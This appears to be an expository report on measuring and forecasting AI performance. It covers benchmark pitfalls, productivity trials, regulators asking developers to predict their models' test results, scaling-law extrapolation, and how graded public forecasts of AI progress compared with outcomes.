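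Mondal and Bhardwaj collected 28 cases from software, education, health care and law in which benchmark results misled people. In one, systems with high scores on coding tests wrote security flaws into nearly 40% of their solutions. Because the collection includes only such failures, a buyer cannot use it to estimate how often benchmark results hold up.

A firm cannot safely replace a timed, randomized trial with a survey of its staff. In the METR trial of early-2025 tools, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, with AI allowed on a random selection of the tasks. Afterwards, they believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time, but they had taken 19% longer on the tasks where they could use it.

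Some programmers refused to work without AI, which spoiled METR's follow-up study, and those who still agree may not be typical. This suggests that firms have a limited time to compare work with and without AI. A firm that wants a fair baseline should therefore choose its measure and collect the data before it gives everyone access.

Mondal and Bhardwaj would judge a tool by how much it changes what a person can do, calculated as their ability after using it minus their ability before. They want this measured separately for each kind of user, goal and setting, and tracked over time, because a tool that speeds people up today may weaken their skills later. But if the two measurements are a year apart, the difference also includes the effects of everything else that changed in that year. At one hospital trust that used AI on chest X-rays, the wait for a CT scan fell from 6 days to 3.6, but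 the trust had reorganised the whole process at the same time. LungIMPACT avoided this problem by comparing days within the same period.

A firm also needs to combine several measures into one verdict. Mondal and Bhardwaj suggest a weighted sum, though they warn that any total hides something. Suppose an assistant raises a firm's speed score by 10 points and lowers its security score by 6. With equal weights, the total is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = +2. If security counts twice as much as speed, the total is about −0.7. A manager who sets the weights after seeing the two scores can therefore report either a gain or a loss.

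## Can a system's test results be predicted before the test is run?

A firm that could predict how a tool would score on the firm's own work could skip much of the testing. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (2024), Alan Chan of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, proposed also using such predictions to find out whether developers understand their own systems. Customers will put a model in many more situations than any evaluator can test. If a developer has seen some test results and still cannot predict how its model will do on further tests, it probably cannot predict how the model will behave for customers either.

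The main example is a regulator that licenses high-risk models. A developer submits its model and the results of its own tests. The regulator writes new tests of the same kind with more varied inputs, and describes them to the developer's staff in a monitored setting where the staff cannot run the model. The staff predict whether the model will pass each test, and the regulator then runs the tests and compares the results with the predictions. If the staff do little better than chance, the regulator could ask for more testing, attach conditions or block the release.

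Chan puts chance at about 50% for yes-or-no questions, but that bar is too low for a model that passes 90% of the tests, because a developer who predicts a pass every time will be right 90% of the time without knowing where the model fails. The proposal also mentions a better standard, which is the accuracy of a control group who know only basic facts such as the model's size. Underestimating a dangerous ability can do more harm than overestimating it, but a regulator who penalised only underestimates would encourage developers to overestimate everything. Chan therefore suggests judging developers' reasoning as well.

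Chan raises the objection that a developer in doubt could run more tests. If those also suggest that the model is safe, a few surprising results may not matter. However, the regulator has to run the new tests anyway, so asking for predictions first adds little work. It would be a bigger problem if nobody could predict test results well, because the predictions would then not distinguish developers who understand their models from those who don't.

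### Equal averages, unequal predictability

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that people choosing a system should care more about its predictability than its performance. It gives a hypothetical example of six self-driving systems, A to F, each with an average score of 62.5%. A's success depends on how winding the road is, B's on how foggy it is, and C's and D's on both. E and F show no simple pattern.

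In an extreme version, A always arrives safely on the straightest 62.5% of roads and never on the others, while F fails at random. A's owner can look at a map, avoid the winding roads and always arrive, but F's owner faces a 37.5% chance of failure on every trip. A forecaster who knows the road can predict A perfectly, for a Brier score of 0. The best possible forecast for F is a 62.5% chance of arrival on every trip, which scores 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.234 on average, hardly better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%.

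The paper calls the conditions in which a system will predictably work its *validity envelope*. It defines unpredictability as the lowest expected error that a given class of predictors can achieve:

unpredictability = min E[*S*(*p̂*, *v*)],

where *p̂* is the forecast, *v* is what happens, *S* is a scoring rule such as the Brier score, and the minimum covers every predictor that someone could build with a given budget. System C is therefore hard to predict for someone who knows only the road, and easier for someone who also knows the weather. A car that crashes on every trip is perfectly predictable, so a buyer has to weigh predictability against performance.

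### Forecasting a score from a description

In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2026, first posted in September 2025), Park, Mendes and colleagues tested whether a language model can forecast a score from a written description alone. They collected 2,290 results from research papers and had a model describe each task and set-up, leaving out the name of the data set and any scores. GPT-5 then predicted each score from the description, on a scale from 0 to 100.

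| Results to predict | GPT-5's average error, in points | Error from always guessing the average |
|---|---|---|
| 767 from papers of 2023–2024 | 14.7 | 21.4 |
| 1,523 from papers of 2025 | 14.6 | 23.0 |
| 79 from papers released in September 2025, with web search | 14.0 | 25.5 |
| 140 that people also predicted | 13.6 | 21.7 |

GPT-5 did about as well on papers from after its training cutoff as on earlier ones, so memory probably explains little of its success. For the 79 newest results, the team made the forecasts before search engines had indexed the papers, and discarded any forecast for which GPT-5 had found the paper. Six graduate students and a professor each made 20 predictions, which were off by 19.6 points on average.

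An average error of 14.6 points is too large for most decisions about deployment. If the errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 18 points. If a firm then needs a system to score at least 70% and GPT-5 predicts 80%, the chance that the true score falls below 70% is about 29%. On accuracy questions where GPT-5 reported high confidence, its average error was as low as 9.9 points, which would still leave about a 21% chance of a score below 70%. The 3-point lead that the retailer wanted from its customer-service agent is far too small to forecast this way.

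The forecasts are more useful for planning. A team designing a benchmark could learn that current models will probably score 95% and make it harder before paying people to write thousands of questions. A firm that needs 90% and gets a forecast of 20% could reasonably try another product first. But all the 2025 results are for GPT-4 or GPT-4o. The study therefore shows that GPT-5 can judge how hard a task is for familiar models, which is easier than predicting what a new model can do.

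### What stronger models know

Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 a system's name, a few public facts and several sample questions from a benchmark, and had it estimate the share of questions the system would answer correctly. Over 400 pairs of system and benchmark, its root-mean-square error was 13 points, so it was off by at most 13 points on average. Always guessing 50% gave a root-mean-square error of 25 points. Opus's estimates were about as accurate as estimates based on eight of the system's graded answers.

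Part of the improvement on GPT-5 may come from the extra information. The system's name was especially useful. With the same sample questions, Opus ordered 81.7% of pairs of systems correctly when it knew only their names, and 82.0% when it had the full description. Most of these systems also predated the end of Opus's training data in June 2026.

The advantage nearly disappears for new systems and new tests, where a forecast would be most useful. On eight benchmarks released after the training cutoff, Opus ordered only 2 percentage points more pairs correctly than a rule that ranks newer systems higher, with a 90% interval from −1 to 6. In a pilot on 13 cases with systems released from June 2026 onwards, Opus's error was 30 points, compared with 32 for guessing 50%. The pilot is too small to be conclusive, but it gives a developer no reason to trust such a forecast for its next model.

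Opus was also much better at predicting which systems would do well than which questions would be hard. On four of five large benchmarks, its estimates explained 69% to 91% of the differences between systems but only 7% to 42% of the differences between questions.

Measured scores are a better guide where they exist. For systems released after the cutoff, published scores on other benchmarks put 83% of pairs in the right order. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) fills in a model's missing benchmark scores from the same kind of evidence. Recent scores are more useful than old ones. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that using the latest result alone, instead of averaging all past results, cut the error by about a third when predicting the next year's performance and by about a fifth when predicting a month ahead.

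### The Stanford competition

Shan and colleagues developed their method for the Predictive AI Evaluation Competition, whose entrants predict whether individual answers are correct instead of predicting average scores. AIMS, the Stanford group that runs the competition, keeps whole benchmarks hidden. For each system and benchmark, an entrant's program receives a description of the system and the text of each question, and gives the probability that the system answered correctly. The organisers split the questions in half. The program can use up to 31 graded answers from one half, and the organisers score its predictions on the other half.

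The program's overall score is a weighted average of its Brier scores after it has seen 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 answers. The first and last scores count for 10% each and the other four for 20% each, so half the weight falls on predictions made with three answers or fewer.

These answers are hidden, but they were already on record, so the test is not prospective. A language model used in an entry could still have read published results of the same benchmark during training. A prospective version would use systems not yet released when entries closed, and the results after the training cutoff suggest it would be much harder.

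Entries closed on 20 November 2026, according to AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition is open*. Two teams have published scores from trial runs on the hidden benchmarks. Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, used no language model and ignored the text of the questions. Their prediction is

(2*m* + *s*) / (2 + *n*),

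where *m* is a starting guess based on past results, *n* is the number of answers revealed and *s* is the number of those that were correct. With a starting guess of 50% and six correct answers out of seven, the prediction is 7/9, or 78%. This rule scored 0.188 in its only trial run. Almost all the benefit came from counting. On public data, starting every system at exactly 50% did slightly better than starting from its past results.

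Shan and colleagues started from Opus's estimate instead. Before any answers were revealed, their program scored 0.199 on 39 hidden cases, with a 90% interval from 0.166 to 0.227. In simulations on identical cases, adding the estimate improved the score from 0.201 to 0.194. In full trials, where each run draws different systems and benchmarks, three runs of an early version without the estimate averaged 0.162, and five later runs with it averaged 0.177, which is worse. The early version had probably drawn easier cases. The final evaluation avoids this problem by giving every team the same cases.

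Knowing a system's average is not enough for a very good Brier score. If a system answers 70% of questions correctly, a program that forecasts a 70% chance of success on every question, hard or easy, gets a Brier score of 0.21. In the simulations, Opus's estimate of the average stopped mattering after about seven revealed answers. A buyer who can grade the answers to ten of its own requests would therefore gain little from asking a language model to forecast the average.

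### Extrapolating from smaller models

A developer planning a very large model has no answers to grade, because the model does not exist yet. It trains a series of small models instead and extends the trend. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's pass rate on part of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. It fitted the curve

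average of −log(pass rate) = *α* × *C*^(−*k*),

where *C* is the computing power used in training, and *α* and *k* are constants estimated from the small models. If *k* were 0.1, a thousandfold increase in computing power would halve the left-hand side, which would raise a typical pass rate from 25% to 50%.

Other developers extrapolate in two steps. They first predict the model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from the computing power used to train it. They then use smaller models to estimate the test score at each level of loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes Meta's version for Llama 3. Meta predicted the probability the model would give to the correct choice in a multiple-choice test, then converted this to accuracy with an S-shaped curve.

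Marin's *About Delphi* reports that the Marin team, which develops language models openly, preregistered the final loss of a model with 25 billion parameters, using 300 times less computing power than the full run. The forecast was within 0.2% of the result. For a later model with 129 billion parameters, the team preregistered a loss of 2.252 before training began. Liang (2026) reports in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the actual loss was lower. A lower loss is better, but the forecast still missed, and how badly depends on the range of results the team had considered likely. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi find in *Conformalized Scaling Laws* that the usual method makes such ranges too narrow for models much larger than those used to fit the scaling law.

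Even a perfect forecast of loss may not predict what a model can do. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. As its success rate on each step rises from 80% to 90% to 99%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 11% to 35% to 90%, so steady progress on the steps looks like a sudden jump on the task. Loss is also an average over a large amount of text, so it can keep falling while the model gets no better, or even worse, at a particular skill. The GPT-4 Technical Report notes that performance on individual HumanEval problems sometimes declines as models grow.

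*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) examined results from earlier training experiments and found that scores on a task usually followed no predictable law. Some rose and then fell, some showed no trend, and some jumped. Citing that work, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) puts the share of tasks that scale reliably as low as 39%. It adds that better metrics reduce the irregularity but don't remove it, and that loss tracks ability more closely if the training data stay the same. A developer that changes its data between the small models and the large one can therefore predict the large model's loss correctly but still be wrong about its scores.

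After this first phase, most developers train a model further, for example by rewarding correct answers. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) tried to predict which problems such training would teach a model to solve. A larger model's pass rate correlated with the actual gains at 0.38 for one starting model and 0.22 for another. The results of an already trained model from a different family gave correlations that were higher by 0.13 and 0.12. Here too, existing test results predicted better than theory, although most of the variation remained unexplained.

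Developers can update their forecasts once training is under way. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed language models the first 20% of each of 682 past training runs, along with the settings and code, and asked them to predict the rest. They scored each forecast by how much it reduced the error of a baseline that assumed nothing would change. On smooth loss curves, GPT-5.6 Sol cut the error by 66%, and a curve-fitting program given no details of the experiment cut it by 62%. On the noisier curves from training with rewards, the best language model cut the error by 43% and the best curve-fitting program by 13%. None of the methods could reliably predict which runs would fail.

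## How well have fixed forecasts of AI progress done?

Developers can sometimes predict the loss of their own next model from smaller ones. Predicting how good the world's best AI system will be in a year is harder, because that depends on what every developer does. Many people have still made such predictions with specific numbers and dates, and enough of those dates have passed to compare the predictions with what happened.

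### The AI Digest survey

In late 2024 the website AI Digest began asking people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 responded. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, compares their forecasts with the results.

Five of the questions were about benchmarks. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that the code a system starts with scores 0 and work at the level of human experts scores 1. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems, Cybench has tasks from professional hacking competitions, OSWorld has simple computer tasks, and FrontierMath has several hundred very hard mathematics problems. Other questions were about public opinion and annualised revenue, which is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate of sales.

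| Question | Figure when people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
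| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

OpenAI announced o3, a model that did much better than its predecessors on two of these benchmarks, while the survey was open.

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. But a forecast can be close to the final score because the record was already close to it when the forecast was made. Anyone who answered the SWE-bench question after o3 came out could have known that the record was 71.7%. The median forecast missed by 7.1 points, not much better than predicting no change, which would have missed by 9.2. Respondents showed more skill on Cybench, where they missed by 20 points but predicting no change would have missed by 47.

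The accuracy of the FrontierMath forecast was also partly luck. The median forecast was about 30% below the result among people who answered before o3 and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards, so the errors largely cancelled out. The starting figure also wasn't strictly comparable with the result, because it came from OpenAI's own tests, while the result came from Epoch AI's tests, on which o3 scored closer to 18.7%.

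Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained it, which is very good calibration. The figure was 58% for revenue and 73% for public opinion.

AI Digest found its respondents mainly through X and its own newsletter, so they were not a cross-section of the field. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those respondents predicted benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected such machines later. As Epoch AI points out, a person can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think benchmarks reveal little about how soon machines will replace workers.

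### Why revenue was harder to forecast than test scores

Respondents had several data points for most benchmarks but few for AI's effects on the economy or public opinion, which Epoch AI thinks is partly why they did worse at forecasting those effects. The figure they had for the three companies' combined revenue, $4.7 billion, was also out of date because it used OpenAI's sales from August 2024. By the end of that year, the combined revenue was about $6.4 billion.

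The old figure explains only part of the error. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times, but it grew about 4.8 times. Even starting from $6.4 billion, the forecast growth would have given only about $22 billion, far below the actual $30.4 billion. Confusion between annualised revenue and sales over the whole year probably explains little, since only two of the 33 people who explained their forecasts had clearly used the yearly total.

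Revenue also has no ceiling. A forecast for a benchmark that stands at 71.7% can be at most 28.3 points too low, but an error in a forecast growth rate has no such limit. Developers work directly on raising benchmark scores, whereas revenue depends on customers and public concern depends on what else is worrying people. Respondents expected the share of Americans most worried about technology to grow to about five times its earlier level, but it grew to about one and a half times that level, so they were not simply too cautious about AI's effects outside the laboratory.

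AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks its models posed. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so the median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. A fourth question had no result because OpenAI dropped the category.

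A respondent who recorded forecasts on 13 December 2024 and graded them on the blog Planned Obsolescence also greatly underestimated revenue but somewhat overestimated benchmark progress. The blog notes that this reverses the conventional wisdom that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate AI's usefulness. Staff at the AI Futures Project found their own recorded forecasts useful enough to repeat the exercise with AI Digest for 2026, according to their *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

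### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 superforecasters and specialists, with 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, some reaching to 2100. It wanted to know whether people who disagreed could persuade each other, and whether those who forecast the near future well held particular views about humanity's survival. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by 2025.

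Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
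| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from specialists. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million. In each of these examples, superforecasters expected less change than specialists, which made them less accurate about AI and more accurate about climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

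Individual forecasters in both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but they failed to beat two very simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat predicting no change, but it did not beat extending the trend.

The simple methods did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change would have done badly on the AI Digest benchmarks, where every record rose. A trend line would have been a more interesting comparison, but Epoch AI did not score one alongside the AI Digest respondents. Organisers of such surveys could enter a trend line at the start with very little effort.

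The tournament also aimed to find out whose views on long-run risk deserve most trust. The correlations between people's accuracy about 2024 and their views on each long-run risk were all close to zero, so nobody can yet use this record to support one side of the argument about extinction by 2100. Skill at short-run forecasting could still be relevant to long-run questions. The differences in accuracy between the tournament's groups were small, and 38 questions may measure each person's skill too roughly to reveal a link. The next large set of questions resolves in 2030.

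### Did everyone underestimate AI?

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, that AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and that the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Developments that company heads said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

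Todd includes his own mistakes. In August 2025 he joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, through which the Forecasting Research Institute regularly collects forecasts from experts, superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that the institute wanted to record what these groups believe about AI, and why, because few people had done so systematically. The institute's reports on individual rounds don't score the panel as a whole, but some early results are available.

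| Question | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems, 2026 | 14% (median expert) | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software task at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert), 3 hours (median member of the public) | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

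The second row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The median expert had not expected a score of 33% on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, until the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score by solving five problems, but the set had only 15, so the median expert's forecast was off by roughly three problems.

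Task length is the time a skilled person would need to do the task. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the record was 1.5 hours when its survey opened on 20 April 2026. METR published the new figure, for Anthropic's Mythos, three days before the survey closed, and it already exceeded the public's median forecast for December.

Only the last of these four questions had reached its date when Todd wrote. Scoring a forecast early can show that it was too low, but not that it was too high. The best score on a benchmark can't fall, so once a system scores 94% in September, a forecast of 32% for December is certain to be too low. A forecast of 99% can't be marked as too high until the year ends, because a system might still reach it. Grading open questions will therefore turn up more underestimates than overestimates, even if forecasters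 make both equally often.

Todd's main conclusion probably holds despite this objection. The tournament's results on AI had all resolved, and they support it, as do the revenue forecasts for 2025. But "almost everyone" is too broad. The AI Digest respondents overestimated both progress on SWE-bench Verified and public concern. In August 2025, Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 was lower than the AI Digest respondents' earlier forecast for the end of 2025, which was almost exactly right. Todd also agreed with most forecasters that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, and so far it hasn't.

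Overall, events have moved a little more slowly than in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI advances extremely fast. Todd cites an estimate that they have moved 70% to 90% as quickly as the scenario described. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project, which created the scenario, found that OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. But OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, and the scenario had predicted that valuation for June.

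The largest underestimates were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems. Their median answer was about 2054. The LEAP panel's experts later gave a 20% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2030 (Bazir, *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*). Todd had given a 7% chance of such a breakthrough by December 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations.

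Forecasters have not always underestimated the pace of AI progress. In a survey, 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed their predictions six years later, after ChatGPT had surprised most of the public, and found that they had got the overall pace about right. Todd suggests that the more recent errors came from expecting a speed-up to partly fade. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 many people, including Todd, guessed that it would continue at a rate between the old trend and the new one, but it stayed on the new trend.

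### Would corrected revenue figures change the scores?

Todd counts revenue as another underestimate. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but according to Todd, the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

Only a very large correction to OpenAI's figures would change the conclusion about the superforecasters. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion in September, so OpenAI needed only $25 billion to bring the total to $90 billion, and it already had about $20 billion at the end of 2025. The median AI Digest forecast for 2025 would also remain an underestimate unless the figure of about $20 billion for OpenAI's revenue at the end of that year was more than $14 billion too high.

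Later corrections to the data are more likely to reverse a close result. *AI 2027* predicted that OpenAI's 2025 revenue would be $18 billion, which was only about 10% too low. If the 2025 figure turned out to be more than $2 billion too high, the prediction would become an overestimate. A downward correction would also make Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026 look worse, and Todd already suspects it may be too high. A question about revenue should therefore state the companies, the date, the source used to settle it, and what happens if that source later corrects its figure.

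### Sixty-nine forecasts graded by the people who made them

The State of AI Report has the longest public record of yearly forecasts discussed here. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades each as a hit, partial or miss, with a sentence of explanation. The report never edits a prediction after publishing it. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it graded 33 as hits, 13 as partials and 23 as misses.

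A partial is a prediction that was right in direction but failed a condition, for example because the event happened on a smaller scale than predicted. The writers give partials half credit, which makes the overall score 57%. Counting them as misses gives 48%, and counting them as hits gives 67%. The choice matters much more for the ten predictions made in 2025. Two were hits, five were partials and three were misses, so the score ranges from 20% to 70% depending on how partials are counted.

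The writers grade their own work and advise readers to treat the partials with suspicion. They also don't attach probabilities to their predictions, which is a bigger obstacle to judging the record. They say that most of the predictions concern unlikely events, such as a particular takeover collapsing, so a coin flip is the wrong comparison. If each prediction had a 20% chance of coming true, the expected number of hits would be about 14 and 33 would be remarkable, but 33 would be a poor result if each had a 60% chance. Nobody recorded the chances at the time, so readers can't tell which is closer to the truth.

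Many of the failed predictions came true later. In 2018 the writers predicted that within a year, access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. They were right to mark it as a miss, because a company that had stockpiled chips in 2018 for a crisis within the year would have wasted its money.

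The record by topic complicates the lesson of the AI Digest survey. In the editions up to 2024, predictions about industry, meaning companies, products and adoption, scored 75%, compared with 63% for research. Predictions about investment and geopolitics scored only 38%. Some of these differences may be due to luck, since there were only ten predictions about industry and four each about investment and geopolitics. Still, they suggest that forecasters can do well on events outside the laboratory when companies are already visibly moving in that direction, and badly when the outcome depends on a single deal or government decision.

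### How many questions is it really?

The AI Digest survey is a smaller sample than its 421 respondents suggest, because they all answered the same few questions and those questions are not independent. Epoch AI notes that systems that do well on one of the five benchmarks tend to do well on the others. When o3 came out, it raised the records on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, which gave people who answered afterwards an advantage on both.

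If the errors on *n* questions have an average correlation of ρ, then the average error is as uncertain as it would be with

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent questions. Five benchmarks with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 5/3, or fewer than two. The tournament's 38 questions would be worth only about eight if the correlation were as low as 0.1. More respondents would not help, because they would all have met the same surprise.

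If the four AI results in the tournament had been independent, the specialists' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 500 chance of all four happening, and one could safely conclude that the specialists were badly wrong. But faster progress in language models made all four more likely. In the extreme case, the joint chance could have been as high as 8.6%, the probability specialists gave the least likely result, and an event can happen even when 8.6% was a sensible forecast.

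*Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking*, which sets out the method for an early Metaculus tournament, calls correlation between questions an unsolved problem. It proposes giving related questions less weight, which prevents a cluster of them from dominating the score but does not add evidence. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of forecasting in general, covering about a million resolved questions and contracts. Collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, though with systematic errors in some highly consequential areas. A million questions are enough to look for such errors subject by subject, but people forecasting AI progress have only a few dozen, most of them from the same unusual period.

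Overconfidence is sometimes visible before the results are known. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Nicholas Carlini asked people several questions about AI and had them give, for each, a range with a 90% chance of containing the answer. When the question was how AI would rank against human entrants in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no possible answer would fall inside more than half of them. The AI Digest respondents did much better on benchmarks, but giving a range was optional, and the well under half who gave one may have been the more careful forecasters.

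We can also learn something early from the panel, because many of its members answer the same question more than once. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that repeated answers may help separate real changes of mind from noise. In 2025 and 2026, panel members rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is the technology of the decade and 8 is the technology of the century. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

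People who have used all the evidence available to them should not be able to predict which way they will change their minds, so their revisions should average about zero over many rounds. If the panel's forecasts keep rising year after year, that will show, long before 2040, that they started too low, but a single rise after a year of fast progress would not be enough to show this.

### Wording and verdicts

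Even when a question specifies a number and a date, organisers often have to make a judgment when it closes. The RE-Bench question quoted in *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* asked for the best score on "the original 7 RE-Bench tasks", but the score of 1.13 used to settle it came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven. Nobody had tested Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, which might have done better. The forecast of 1.1 was close to the published score, but the best score on all seven tasks with every leading model tested could have been noticeably different.

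OSWorld changed during the year, so respondents who forecast 60% had in effect forecast the score on a different test. Its maintainers rewrote most of the tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages, which can change. After first publishing its analysis, Epoch AI also raised the result from 66.3% to 72.6%, which increased the median forecast's error from about 6 points to about 13.

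How a forecasting question resolves can depend on one word. The median expert on the panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that this did not count because Anthropic had already released both models. A question about restricting access might have resolved within days. The institute followed its written rule, but a reader who cares about government control of AI may still learn more from the suspension than from the decision not to count it.

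Wording can also mislead when organisers report the forecasts. The panel's members had to say which of three scenarios (slow, moderate or rapid progress) would best match reality. In a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch announcement, a reader objected that the institute had reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. The two differ because the scenario that matches best may still match badly. The institute agreed to correct its report.

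Self-grading is less of a problem when the scoring rule leaves little to judgement. Epoch AI wrote its analysis with the survey's organisers, but comparing 62% with 82% takes no judgement. The State of AI Report's "partial" grades leave more room for generous scoring, as does an essay like Todd's, in which the writer also chooses which forecasts to include.

### Forecasting the field and testing one system

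A forecast of AI progress and a test of a single system can both be fixed before the results are known, but they are used to answer different questions.

| | Forecast of AI progress | Frozen test of one system |
|---|---|---|
| What people predict | The best result that any system reaches by a date, or an effect on society | How one version of a system does on a stated task |
| Who sets the criteria | The survey's organisers, often using other people's benchmarks and companies' announcements | The evaluator, or the firm that will use the system |
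| When it resolves | After months, years or decades | After days or weeks for many tests, and years for some medical trials |
| How to get more evidence | Wait for more questions to resolve | Test more cases |
| Who can use the result | Governments, investors and others planning for future systems | Anyone deciding whether to use that version |

The retailer that tests a customer-service agent can reduce the role of luck by including more customers, but AI Digest cannot repeat 2025 to get more data. The retailer also collects its own data, whereas people who forecast AI progress rely on others to run benchmarks or publish revenue figures. But the retailer's result does little to help a government decide now what rules it will need in 2028.

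Forecasters could adopt some of the retailer's discipline. Before opening its survey, AI Digest could have saved a copy of OSWorld and arranged for someone to run it and all seven RE-Bench tasks in December 2025 on the newest model from each of three named companies. Respondents would then have been forecasting results on fixed tests. The organisers would have had to pay for the runs and might have missed a record set by a fourth company, but they would not have had to accept a result based on only five of the seven RE-Bench tasks.

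## What can a fixed test establish about risk?

An evaluator who runs a safety test 300 times and sees no failures cannot rule out that the system fails about once in every hundred uses. If people use it a million times a day, it could fail 10,000 times a day.

The figure comes from a short calculation. Suppose the system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The evaluator looks for the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

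(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*.

If a system has no failures in 300 trials, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate, *p*, is 0.99%. At any higher failure rate, the test would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. For *n* trials, *p* is roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three, and it has been used in medicine since at least 1983.

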